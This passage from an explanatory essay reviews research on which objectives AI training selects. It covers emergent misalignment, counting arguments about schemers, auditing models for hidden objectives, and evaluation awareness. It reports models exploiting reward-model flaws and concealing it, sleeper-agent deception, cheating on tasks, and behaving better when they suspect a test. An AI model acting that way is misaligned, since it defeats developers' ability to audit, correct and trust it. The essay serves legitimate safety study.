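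In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) turned this into a general technique. They add an instruction asking for the unwanted behaviour during fine-tuning and remove it when the model is in use. In their simplest example, every training answer is in Spanish and in capital letters, and a model trained on these answers learns both habits. If the training prompts include "You always speak in Spanish", the model afterwards answers in English but often still uses capitals. If the instruction asks for capitals instead, the model learns Spanish without the capitals.

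The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment from insecure code, examples of cheating on tasks and the unpopular tastes, but the models still learned the narrow behaviour in each case. Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the examples less surprising. A model that already predicts that a malicious assistant will write insecure code doesn't have to change its general behaviour much to fit the data. A similarly worded instruction that didn't mention the unwanted behaviour had no such effect, which supports this explanation.

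But the model may learn to misbehave only in certain contexts. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) repeated the control experiment, in which users asked for insecure code, with GPT-4.1. The model gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When the questions were worded like the training prompts, with a note about preparing materials for a class, 7.1% of its answers were misaligned. The questions in the original control experiment therefore missed some of the misconduct, at least for this model.

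The trigger can depend on wording more than on meaning. In one experiment, the training data included answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, and the inoculation prompt was "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Inoculated models almost never said they were Hitler when given no system prompt, but nearly always did when given the inoculation prompt. They also did at substantial rates when the prompt was "Never adopt any unexpected characters".

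The effect is weaker when the training answers come from the model itself. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions. With the inoculation prompt present, the model later gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 11.6% of the time if it had written the training answers itself, and 21.6% of the time if another model had written them. Including written reasoning in the training data also weakened the effect. Neither condition eliminated it, but both are closer to how companies train their models with reinforcement learning, so the effect may be smaller there.

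### Which objectives did training favour?

The game-playing agents and the models that chose A learned to rely on an easily detected feature that was present in every rewarded example, such as a direction, a colour or the position of an answer. A bias towards the simplest objective could explain these results, but it fits emergent misalignment less well. Training often produced models that harmed people in many different ways, even though "write insecure code" seems at least as simple an objective.

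What is easy to learn may depend on what the network already represents. A network starting from random weights has no concept of a coin, while a language model was trained on a lot of text about malicious characters and may need only a small change to imitate them. This is consistent with Tan and colleagues' explanation of inoculation and with Zhang and colleagues' finding that a model's activations before fine-tuning predict which questions will later draw misaligned answers.

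The results conflict on whether more capable models are safer. Larger Qwen2.5 models were less likely to learn the shortcut of choosing option A, but emergent misalignment was stronger in more capable models. One possible reason is that the larger Qwen2.5 models already earned nearly the full reward by solving most of the maths problems, so changing could add little to it, whereas a model that normally writes secure code has to change to fit the insecure examples. This can't be the full explanation, because Llama 3.1-8B could also solve most of the problems and still learned to choose A.

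The results also seem to conflict on how much varied data is enough. Placing the coin at random in 2% of levels largely corrected the CoinRun agent, while the maze agents needed variation in up to 10%. In work on emergent misalignment, Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when the conversations made up only 10% of the data, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions. But when they asked it to format its answers as Python strings, the rate was 25%, and it was still 22% when conversations made up 80% of the data.

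Part of the disagreement among studies of such mixtures comes from measurement. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* examines this disagreement and finds that lengthening the test prompts substantially changes the measured rate.

The added data also differ in what they rule out. A coin in the middle of a level rules out the objective of always going right, because an agent that runs past the coin loses the reward. A helpful conversation about holidays rules out being malicious everywhere, but not being malicious only when a prompt looks like code. Harmless answers to prompts that look like code would rule that out, but more conversations about holidays would not.

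## Why do neural networks favour some solutions over others?

Seven inputs that are each on or off have 128 possible combinations. A yes-or-no function assigns one answer to each combination, so there are 2¹²⁸ such functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. If we give a learner the right answers for 64 combinations, 2⁶⁴ functions still fit. A learner that weighted those functions equally would do no better than chance on the combinations it had not seen, as in the earlier example of an agent with two buttons in each of ten rooms.

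Neural networks do far better than chance on unseen inputs when the right answers follow a simple pattern, although even a modest network can represent almost all of the functions that fit the training data. Some inductive bias must therefore favour a tiny share of those functions. The same bias presumably influences which objective a network learns when several earn equal reward during training, as when the CoinRun agents consistently went right instead of going for the coin.

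### Random weights and simple functions

A network's weights determine which function it computes, and many settings of the weights can compute the same function. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) calls the mapping from settings to functions the *parameter-function map*. If many more settings compute one function than another, random weights will produce the first function more often.

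Even a single artificial neuron with random weights favours some functions over others. Suppose it has two inputs, x and y, each 0 or 1, and outputs yes if ux + vy + b is positive and no otherwise. If u, v and b are drawn independently from the same normal distribution, centred on zero, the neuron outputs no for every input in 28% of draws, because this only requires b to be negative and u and v not to outweigh it, separately or together. It outputs yes only when both inputs are 1 in just 1.5% of draws, because u + b and v + b must both be negative while u + v + b is positive.

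Now suppose we know that the right answer is no when both inputs are 0 and when only x is 1. Four functions fit, including the one that always answers no. That function would have a probability of 25% if we picked evenly among the four, but it has a probability of 74% if we draw weights at random and keep only those that fit.

Valle Pérez and colleagues did the same for a network with seven binary inputs and two hidden layers of 40 units, drawing up to ten billion settings of the weights. The functions that came up most often were all simple, in the sense that a short description could reproduce their 128 answers. This agrees with a theoretical limit on the probability of a function f,

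P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where K(f) approximates the function's Kolmogorov complexity, and a and b are constants that depend on the network. The limit implies that complex functions must be rare, but not that every simple function is common.

Networks favour simple functions and also predict well, but this does not prove that one causes the other. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, point out that earlier work could not settle the question because it could not vary the preference for simplicity much. They used a type of network in which this preference weakens when the starting weights are more widely spread. After training on 64 of the 128 combinations, the networks with the weaker preference made many more mistakes on the rest when the true function was simple, but both kinds did badly when it was very complex.

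Even the weaker preference for simplicity made the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. But the number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity, so complex functions can still be more probable in total. In the networks with the stronger preference, the probability of each function fell with complexity about as fast as the number of functions grew, so the two effects nearly cancelled.

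A preference for simplicity can also be too strong. The function that the strongly biased networks learned most often was typically simpler than the true one.

### Does gradient descent follow the same odds?

Developers start from random weights and use *stochastic gradient descent*, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error on a small batch of examples. This procedure could favour different solutions from those found by drawing weights at random until a setting fits.

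Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* by training a million networks to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones. Each network learned to classify 10,000 images perfectly and then classified 100 new ones, which can be labelled in about 10³⁰ ways. Mingard and colleagues compared how often each labelling occurred with the probability that a network with random weights would produce it, given that the network fits the training images. They estimated that probability with a Gaussian process, a model that matches random networks exactly when their layers are infinitely wide.

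The two methods had 913 sets of answers in common, which accounted for 97.7% of the trained networks and 99.96% of the random samples. The two methods' probabilities for a given set of answers typically agreed to within a factor of ten. The experiment gave similar results with other network designs, film reviews, pictures of clothing, and several variants of gradient descent. Mingard and colleagues concluded that most of the bias comes from the parameter-function map and is present before training starts.

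Differences within a factor of ten can still matter to an engineer. The trained networks misclassified 1.88% of the new images, compared with 1.61% for the random samples, and changing the batch size or the variant of gradient descent shifted the odds slightly. The tasks had only two possible answers, and the comparison relied on approximations. Mingard and colleagues note that Wenzel and colleagues (2020) found larger differences with another method of estimating the random samples.

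The new images also came from the same source as the training images. Two procedures can give the same answers for ordinary handwritten digits but different answers for unfamiliar inputs, so this experiment is weak evidence about what networks do when conditions change.

There is a theoretical reason to expect training to behave somewhat like Bayesian sampling. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) compares training with a random process that visits each setting of the weights in proportion to its probability given the data. The two would match if the noise from small batches had the right strength and was the same everywhere and in every direction. These conditions are idealised, so the resemblance has to be measured in real networks.

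### Free energy

Sumio Watanabe's *singular learning theory* gives a more precise account of the trade-off between simplicity and fit. It concerns a Bayesian learner, which starts with a probability for every setting of the weights and updates all of them as data arrive. The probability that ends up near a particular solution is proportional to exp(−F), where F is the solution's *free energy*. For a large number of examples n,

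F ≈ nL + λ log n.

L is the solution's average loss per example, which measures how badly it fits, and λ, the *local learning coefficient*, measures its effective complexity. The logarithm is natural. The solution with the lowest free energy is the most probable.

*Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) defines a solution's λ using the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, this volume shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, so a small λ means that many nearby settings are almost as good. In a simple statistical model with d parameters, λ is d/2, but it is usually lower in a neural network because some changes to the weights make no difference.

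For example, *Math for AI safety* (2026) considers two weights between −1 and 1 with a loss of a²b². The loss is zero whenever either weight is zero, and 5.6% of settings have a loss below 0.0001. If the loss were a² + b², both weights would have to be close to zero, and only 0.008% of settings would have a loss that low. Both losses have two weights, but λ is 1/2 for the first and 1 for the second.

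Suppose a network could learn either a simple solution with λ = 10 or a complex one with λ = 50, and the simple solution's loss is higher by 0.0001. The simple solution has the lower free energy as long as

0.0001n < 40 log n,

which holds until about 6.3 million examples. The change is abrupt. With 50,000 fewer examples, the odds are about 100 to 1 in favour of the simple solution, and with 50,000 more, they are about 100 to 1 against it.

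If the two solutions have the same loss, the first term cancels and the odds in favour of the simple one are n⁴⁰ to 1. More data of the same kind then strengthen the preference for the simple solution, even if the developers wanted the complex one. Examples that distinguish the two can reverse the preference. If the simple solution's loss were higher by 0.02, perhaps because it was 1 unit higher on 2% of the examples, the complex solution would become the more probable one after about 20,000 examples instead of 6.3 million.

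The formula omits smaller terms, including one for the initial probability of each region of weights. *Programs as Singularities* (2025), which applies the theory to learning computer programs, says that some of these terms probably matter and describes the learning coefficient as a starting point.

The formula applies to Bayesian learning and may not describe gradient descent accurately. A Bayesian learner compares all settings of the weights at once, whereas gradient descent follows a single path and may never come near the most probable solution. *You Are What You Eat* (2025), which argues that AI alignment depends on understanding how data shape a network's structure, acknowledges this difference but reports that the theory has usefully guided experiments on how that structure develops. *Math for AI safety* calls it a central open question whether the theory predicts which solutions gradient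 descent selects.

Two papers apply the theory to problems close to the choice of objective. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) derives a version for reinforcement learning, with regret in place of loss. It predicts that agents develop in stages, from simple policies with high regret to complex policies with low regret. On this account, an agent might learn to go right before it learned to find coins. It would have no reason to learn the second if going right already had no regret in training. *Patterning* (2026) uses measurements of how training data affect a network's structure to work out how to change the data to get a desired structure. One of its targets is the learning coefficient, which determines which solution is favoured among those with equal loss.

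### Are there more ways to have a hidden motive?

Some researchers have tried to predict the objectives of future AI systems by counting the objectives that fit training. The best-known case concerns *schemers*, systems that behave well in training only so that they can gain power later for some other purpose. Joe Carlsmith's 2023 report *Scheming AIs* observes that almost any long-term goal could give a system a reason to do this, while a system that is not scheming needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward. On this argument, there are "more" possible schemers, so other things equal we should expect training to produce one. Carlsmith puts more trust in a looser version, in which scheming deserves substantial weight simply because training seems to have many ways to produce it.

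Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never generalise. In one experiment they cite, a network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million such sums, and almost every function that fits those examples gets nearly all the other sums wrong. Yet networks do generalise, and wider ones usually generalise better, even though they can represent more of the functions that fail.

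Networks can learn functions that fit the training data but generalise badly. Belrose and Pope describe work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks to classify the training data almost perfectly but new data no better than chance. The weights of these networks were often close to those that ordinary training finds, yet ordinary training reached 98.5% accuracy on new data. Belrose and Pope conclude that the number of solutions of a given kind does not indicate how likely training is to produce one, and they put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

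Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, replied in the comments that his own argument had always been about programs, not functions. He counts programs as if a computer ran an endless string of coin tosses. A program of k bits then has a probability of 2^(−k), because only the first k tosses have to match it. Suppose a program that always answers no takes 10 bits, and one that memorises the 64 known answers and gives arbitrary answers to the rest takes 20 bits, plus 64 for the arbitrary answers. The second program has 2⁶⁴ versions, but their combined probability is only 2⁻²⁰, so the simple rule is about 1,000 times as probable. Counting programs therefore correctly predicts that a learner will generalise.

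The same calculation can favour scheming. Suppose it takes 20 bits to specify the intended goal but only 15 to specify that the system has some long-term goal, without saying which. Each particular scheming goal may be very improbable, but together they have a probability of 2⁻¹⁵, 32 times that of the intended goal. If the 15 were 25, the intended goal would be 32 times as probable as all the scheming goals together. Hubinger presents the lower number as an assumption, so the argument shows what scheming would require but not that it is likely.

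| What one counts | Ordinary generalisation | Hidden motives |
|---|---|---|
| Functions | Wrongly predicts that networks fail on new cases | Most functions that fit behave arbitrarily elsewhere, which is not scheming |
| Programs, giving shorter ones more weight | Predicts that simple rules win | Depends on whether "some long-term goal" takes fewer bits than the intended goal |
| Settings of the weights | Predicts that simple rules win, as experiments on small networks confirm | Unknown |

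Training adjusts the weights, so the last row is the most relevant. Hubinger agrees that counting functions is wrong and that nobody understands real networks well enough to do the count properly, but considers counting programs a reasonable first approximation. Belrose objects that neural networks are nothing like programs made of coin tosses. She and Pope also cite evidence that networks favour functions whose output changes little when the input changes little, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour drastically at a subtle sign that it was no longer being watched.

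Hubinger points to his "Sleeper Agents" experiments, in which larger language models kept reasoning deceptively despite safety training. Critics answered that he and his colleagues had directly trained the models to behave deceptively. The experiments show that safety training does not always remove such behaviour, but they are much weaker evidence about whether it would arise without such direct training.

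It is also unclear whether random weights could produce a schemer at all, since they almost never produce anything that can plan. One commenter on the essay accepts this but points out that anyone asking about the motives of a powerful AI system has already assumed that it can plan. We would then need to count how many of the capable systems have each motive, and measurements on seven binary inputs help little with that.

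### Does an AI system have a separate goal to count?

Hubinger's calculation also assumes that a network contains a model of the world, a search procedure and an objective, so that one could replace the objective without changing the rest. Belrose and Pope doubt that training produces such a structure, because keeping knowledge and planning general enough for any goal takes a lot of resources. They describe a hospital system in which a language model proposes plans for an operation and a second program picks the one least likely to lead to a lawsuit. The system has an explicit objective, but its behaviour depends just as much on which plans the language model tends to propose.

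Belrose and Pope go further and argue that a goal is only a way of summarising behaviour. The philosopher Jerry Fodor asked whether a frog that snaps at flies is aiming at flies or at small black dots. Belrose and Pope think there doesn't have to be a precise answer, and that training only has to produce the right behaviour in the situations a system is likely to meet. This is reasonable as long as those situations resemble training, but the two descriptions of the frog predict different behaviour if someone rolls black pellets past it.

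Carlsmith defends the looser argument with an analogy. If a town has 1,000 Chinese restaurants and about 100 others, we can reasonably take seriously the possibility that Bob ate at a Chinese one, even if he did not choose at random. Carlsmith accepts that evidence about what training favours could make schemers seem quite unlikely. The analogy supports keeping the possibility of schemers in mind, but it works because we already know what counts as one restaurant.

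*Counting arguments in AI safety*, an online essay from May 2026, argues that there is no equally natural unit for goals. It compares the problem to Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle. The answer depends on what "random" means. It is 1/3 if we pick the chord's two ends at random on the circle, 1/2 if we pick its midpoint at random along a radius, and 1/4 if we pick its midpoint at random from the whole disc.

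A reader objected that goals compatible with human welfare would be rare among almost any set of possible goals. The essay's author replied that most possible DNA sequences for an animal as clever as a mouse would produce one without legs, yet evolution regularly produces legs. Rarity matters less when a strong process selects among the possibilities. The reply removes one reason for confidence in a bad outcome, but it gives no reason for confidence in a good one, because it does not show that AI training selects for human welfare as reliably as evolution selects for legs.

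### Motives that earn equal reward

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, another online essay, predicts an AI's motives from how training selects them. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever inside a network led to rewarded behaviour, so any motive should gain influence to the extent that acting on it earns reward. The essay's example is an AI system that writes code and receives reward for passing tests and for a good score from a second model that judges its work.

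| Motive | Reward in training | What else might favour or disfavour it |
|---|---|---|
| Getting reward, or something closely tied to it | Full | One general motive covers every task, and acting on it takes less reasoning than scheming |
| A long-term goal that requires being put into use | Full, if the system plans well | There are very many such goals, but working out how reward serves them takes time |
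| A patchwork of narrow drives, such as passing tests and pleasing the judge | Full, on familiar tasks | Narrow drives are quick to act on but give no guidance on new kinds of task |
| What the developers intended | Less than full if some tests are wrong | Human text and the developers' instructions make it familiar |

Reward does not distinguish among the first three, so the outcome depends on the considerations in the last column, which the essay calls implicit priors. The intended motive can be at a disadvantage, for example when a test contains an error. A system that cares about correct code fails that test, while a system that cares about passing tests can earn the reward by writing code with the same error.

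The disadvantage may not be decisive, because training stops well short of the maximum reward. Many language models never try certain forms of cheating during training, so reward never reinforces those behaviours. The order of events may also matter, because a system penalised early for a crude cheat may never discover a subtler version that would have earned reward. The essay acknowledges that its model will not predict much if such accidents have a large effect.

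Developers add a second round of selection when they test a system and decide whether to release it. This can remove systems that openly chase reward, but a competent schemer has a reason to pass the tests. A follow-up essay, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, adds that a system's motives may change as it reflects on them or exchanges ideas with other systems, and that reflection might be the main influence.

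### Characters learned in pretraining

Language models start reinforcement learning strongly biased towards some solutions, because they have learned to predict an enormous amount of text. Predicting a novel or a forum discussion requires some representation of the people in it and what they want. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose in *The Persona Selection Model* that later training mostly selects and refines one of these characters, called the Assistant. On this view, each training example is evidence about what sort of character would give that answer.

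Suppose a model initially assigns an honest Assistant 999 times the probability of a malicious one. The honest character leaves a security flaw in its code by accident 1% of the time, and the malicious one adds a flaw on purpose 50% of the time. By Bayes' rule, each flawed answer multiplies the odds of malice by 50. After one flawed answer, the honest character is still about 20 times as probable as the malicious one, but after two, the malicious character is about 2.5 times as probable. If the user asked for insecure code and both characters would comply, the flawed answers don't change the odds.

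This gives a simple account of why training on insecure code can cause broad misconduct, and why it causes less when the prompt asks for the flaws. But exact updating would predict a much stronger effect. The thousands of flawed answers in Betley and colleagues' experiment should have left an honest character with virtually no probability, yet the model gave harmful answers to only a minority of their selected questions. Other characters, such as a sarcastic or careless one, may explain part of the difference. Li and colleagues' finding that removing another model's misconduct direction made things worse is also hard to explain with a single malicious character.

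Marks and colleagues cite evidence that does not involve misconduct. In 2023, Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many descriptions of an assistant called Pangolin that answers in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although its training included no examples of Pangolin doing so. Marks and colleagues also started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about hiding a secret goal, and the model continued by giving the goal as making paperclips. Its training is very unlikely to have rewarded an interest in paperclips, but making them is a standard example of an AI's goal in writing about dangerous AI.

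Measurements inside the models also support this. Researchers can make the Assistant sarcastic or secretive by adding the patterns of activity that represent these traits in human characters. This shows that the Assistant draws on representations of other characters, though it may also draw on something else. Marks and colleagues leave open whether the underlying network could have aims of its own and merely play the Assistant.

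If the main candidates for a model's goals come from characters learned in pretraining, counting all possible goals is a poor way to predict which one it acquires. A goal that is common in stories may be easier to learn than one with a shorter description. Whether this holds may depend on how much reinforcement learning follows pretraining. A commenter on the online version of *The persona selection model* points to the scenario *AI 2027*, in which reinforcement learning comes to use more computing power than pretraining and distorts the existing character instead of selecting a different one.

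## Can the objective of an AI system be read from its outputs or internals?

It is easier to investigate an AI system's objective than a person's. Researchers can run the system many times from the same starting point, change one sentence of its input, compare it with a copy from before its last round of training, and record every number inside it. The system may still have learned any of several objectives that earned the same reward in training, and these methods differ in which of those objectives they can distinguish.

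### Recovering a reward from a change in behaviour

Developers often finish training a language model with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). They train the model to write responses that score highly under a *reward model*, a network that has learned to predict which responses people prefer. A penalty keeps the tuned model close to the starting model. The tuned model therefore resembles an entropy-regularised agent, except that it is rewarded for staying close to the starting model instead of for randomness.

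Let π₀(y|x) be the probability that the earlier model gives response y to prompt x, and let β be the strength of the penalty. If training finds the best policy, the tuned model's probabilities are

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp(R(x, y) / β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives the reward:

R(x, y) = β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

Suppose the earlier model answers a complaint rudely 60% of the time, curtly 30% and politely 10%, while the tuned model answers rudely 10% of the time, curtly 30% and politely 60%. With β = 1, the rewards are −1.79 for the rude answer, 0 for the curt one and 1.79 for the polite one, plus the same unknown constant for all three.

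This constant can differ between prompts, like the reward for sunshine in the earlier example. It doesn't affect the behaviour of a model that only answers what people ask, but a model that could steer the conversation would steer it towards topics where the constant is high. Potential shaping also lets us divide the reward for a response among its words in many ways.

The formula also measures only what tuning changed. If a model flattered its users 90% of the time before tuning and still does, the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the recovered reward gives no weight to flattery. The formula would likewise miss an objective that the model acquired in earlier training.

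*IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates the ratio from samples alone. It mixes one response from the tuned model with several from the earlier model and trains a network to pick out the tuned model's response. In the example above, suppose the network is given one polite and one rude answer. The odds that the polite one came from the tuned model are 0.6 × 0.6 to 0.1 × 0.1, or 36 to 1. The logarithm of 36 is 3.58, which is the gap between the two rewards.

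They tested this on models whose reward they knew. The recovered reward had a correlation of at least 0.89 with the true one, and models trained on it won about half of their comparisons with the original tuned models. They then decomposed the recovered reward with a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that expresses another network's activations as a combination of a few features that a person can often interpret. Some features contributed an unusually large share of the reward for responses that exploited flaws in the reward model, such as by being needlessly long. Using these features, they identified such responses with a precision above 90%. But they needed examples of the exploit to find the features, so someone had to have noticed it already.

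Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that several rewards can produce the same policy, but say their method only needs a reward that faithfully explains the change in behaviour, not the original reward. This is reasonable for repairing a known fault. But any reward in the feasible set would pass the test of training a model that behaves like the original, so passing it is not evidence for one of these rewards over another.

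### Classifying well and recovering the wrong reward

Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, applied the maximum-margin rule to two small language models with 70 million and 410 million parameters. They trained the models to be less toxic, using a known reward model. They then paired non-toxic text from the tuned model with toxic text from the untuned one and looked for a reward that separated the two. On 500 test sentences, half of them toxic, the recovered reward had the right sign 84% of the time for the smaller model and 89% for the larger one.

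The pairs already contained much of the answer, because in each one the preferred text was clean and the other was toxic. An auditor who didn't know the training was about toxicity could not have chosen them. Joselowitz and colleagues also trained new models on the recovered rewards. For the smaller model, the probability of toxic output fell from 12.4% to 6.2%, compared with 6.7% under the original reward. For the larger model, it fell from 23.7% to 22.3%, compared with 22.2% under the original. The larger model's result is weak evidence that the rewards match, since the original reward had barely changed that model either.

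Training produced a different reward after each of 60 passes through the data. Eight of these classified text about equally well, but some mainly penalised toxic sentences while others mainly rewarded clean ones. Part of this difference may be only a shift in the rewards' zero point, which would not change behaviour. Joselowitz and colleagues consider this variety a strength because a developer can choose the reward that suits the task. That choice is useful for training another model, but it leaves eight possible accounts of what this model was trained to do.

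In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) try to narrow the set of feasible rewards by taking the pairs that the recovered reward misranks or scores almost equally, and requiring the preferred response to outscore the other by a larger margin. They prove that this shrinks the set, as any stricter requirement would. However, if a reward already ranks every pair correctly, multiplying it by a large enough number will meet any margin. Unless the size of rewards is limited, the maximum-margin version of the theorem therefore rules out none of the strict rankings that already fitted the pairs.

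Their experiments also show that classifying well is not the same as recovering the right reward. The table compares three versions of their maximum-entropy method on a 410-million-parameter model. F1 measures classification accuracy, with 1 as a perfect score. The distance is a STARC metric that here ranges from 0 to 2.

| How the method chooses difficult pairs | F1 | Distance from the true reward |
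|---|---|---|
| It treats all pairs alike | 0.760 | 0.709 |
| It uses the true toxicity labels | 0.757 | 0.628 |
| It uses its own uncertainty | 0.802 | 0.822 |

The version that classified best was the furthest from the true reward, although the paper's text lists its distance as the smallest. The version that came closest needed the true labels, which an auditor looking for an unknown objective would not have. Patel and colleagues also report that models retrained with their rewards produced toxic text about 6% of the time, compared with 9% for standard methods and 4% for the true reward. A reward can evidently help reduce toxicity without faithfully copying the one the original model learned from.

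### Can auditors find an objective that someone has hidden?

The experiments so far started from a known topic. Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues set a harder test in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), asking teams to find a language model's objective without being told what it was. The objective was to get high scores from reward models, including by exploiting their flaws. The researchers wrote documents describing 52 invented flaws, such as giving recipes higher scores if they include chocolate, and trained the model on them. They then trained it to exploit some of these flaws and to conceal that it was doing so.

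The model also exploited flaws it had only read about. This is evidence that it had learned something more general than a list of habits, for the same reason that rewiring the buttons can distinguish an agent that likes B from one that likes pressing "move". It doesn't show whether the model's objective was to get high scores or whether it was imitating the kind of AI system the documents described.

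Three of the four teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective within the three days allowed. The fourth team could only chat with the model and did not find it. The successful teams searched the training data, examined features from a sparse autoencoder and tried unusual prompts. The researchers later found that the model would sometimes reveal its objective when asked to write the user's side of a conversation, because it had learned to hide the objective only in its role as the assistant.

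Only one team lacked access to the weights and data, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the weights, the data and the teams' skill. The data were also unusually helpful because they contained documents that explicitly described the flaws, which a developer who gives a model a bad objective by accident won't have.

Automated auditors have done less well. Later in 2025, Anthropic described an AI agent that found the same model's objective in 13% of its attempts, or 42% when a second agent combined the findings of many attempts. *AuditBench* (Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour. Models that had learned the behaviour from documents were easier to audit than models that had learned it from examples, which supports the worry about helpful data. The automated auditor did best with tools that only prompted the model in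 varied ways. Tools that examined the model's internals sometimes helped, but tools that worked well on their own often didn't help the auditor when it had to decide how to use them.

These results differ on how much it helps to examine a model's internals, perhaps because human experts are better at following up ambiguous leads. They consistently show that asking the model directly is a poor method. The auditors in all these tests also knew there was something to find, which makes it easier to keep looking. The tests therefore don't measure how often an auditor would raise a false alarm about an ordinary model.

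### Fitting a utility function to a model's choices

Instead of looking for one hidden objective, an auditor can ask a model to choose between many outcomes and fit a number to each. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues did this in *Utility Engineering*, also published in 2025. They asked models which of two outcomes they preferred and assumed that each outcome has an average utility μ and some random variation with variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is then

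Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²)),

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a number. If the averages differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose the better outcome 84% of the time.

This formula fitted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones, and larger models were less likely to have circular preferences, such as preferring x to y, y to z and z to x. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems emerge as models grow. They also calculated exchange rates from the models' choices, and inferred that OpenAI's GPT-4o valued one life in Japan about as much as ten in the United States.

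A good fit shows that the choices are consistent with each other, but it doesn't show what produced them. Mazeika and colleagues asked each question with the options in both orders and averaged the results, so a model that always answers "A" gives each outcome 50%. They interpret this as indifference, which is right if the model answers "A" because it cannot decide between the outcomes. But a model that answers "A" without reading the options also gets 50%, as would the models that learned to choose option A on maths problems.

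A second difficulty is that the question forces a choice. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell tested how stable such results are and found that models' apparent cultural values changed substantially with the format of the question. GPT-4o's ranking of lives by nationality was also much weaker when the model could call two outcomes equal.

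One could still credit a model with preferences, since people's choices also depend on wording, as in the experiments that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, and we credit people with preferences. Even then, nobody should use the fitted numbers to predict what a model will do in another format. A rate of ten lives to one is a forecast about a decision that GPT-4o has never made, based on answers that a small change to the question can alter. Testing it would require having the model allocate something, such as places in a queue for treatment, and comparing its allocations with the fitted utilities.

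### Why suspicion of a test matters

Any finite test leaves some situations untried. If the system can also tell that someone is testing it, more tests of the same kind may not help. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) states this as a theorem about identifiability. It defines a system as *evaluation-aware* if its behaviour depends on a signal that carries some information about whether it is in a test. The signal might be an artificial-looking prompt or a suspiciously convenient opportunity to cheat.

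Two policies illustrate the argument. One always behaves well, and the other behaves well when the signal indicates a test and badly otherwise. If every test gives off the signal, the two policies are observationally equivalent during testing. The argument applies only if the system is flexible enough to follow the second policy and can recognise the tests.

To show that such a policy can exist in practice, Santos-Grueiro used ordinary supervised training to fine-tune a language model with 3 billion parameters. The model complied perfectly when the prompt made clear that it was a test, but less reliably when the prompt only implied this. The experiment doesn't show how often models acquire such policies without anyone intending it. The theorem doesn't require a scheming system, because a model that has merely overfitted to the style of test prompts can produce the same results.

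Real systems recognise only some tests, and clean results become weaker evidence as that share rises. Suppose we think there is a 10% chance that a system follows the second policy, and that it would then misbehave in 20% of the situations it takes to be real. If it never suspected a test, 50 clean results would lower our estimate from 10% to less than one in 500,000. If it suspected 96% of the tests, it would misbehave in only 0.8% of all tests, and 50 clean results would lower our estimate only to about 7%. If it suspected every test, our estimate would stay at 10%.

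*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a post by the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The technical report behind the post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), concludes that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than the Institute expected.

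A model that suspects it is being tested may still behave as it otherwise would, so we also need to know how much the suspicion changes its behaviour. The blogger peralice (2026) measured this in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* by taking a task in which models tend to cheat and adding one line saying that it was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor Fable 5.1's hardly changed (57% to 53%). Fable 5.2 also almost never cheated on most of the tasks in a benchmark designed to catch cheating, yet it exploited a flaw in an ordinary programming task. The work took a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative, but it makes the comparison we need, between the same task with and without the added line.

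Anthropic has checked its models' internals for signs that they suspect they are being tested. An investigator with interpretability tools examines each transcript, and a second model judges whether the internal readings connect awareness of a test to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the second model found such a connection in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. The post criticises Anthropic for saying little about whether those choices would have been better or worse without the suspicion. A model that is more careful in tests makes the results too favourable, but one that takes a situation to be a harmless game may behave worse than it would if it thought the situation was real.

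### Did the model hold a false belief or a bad objective?

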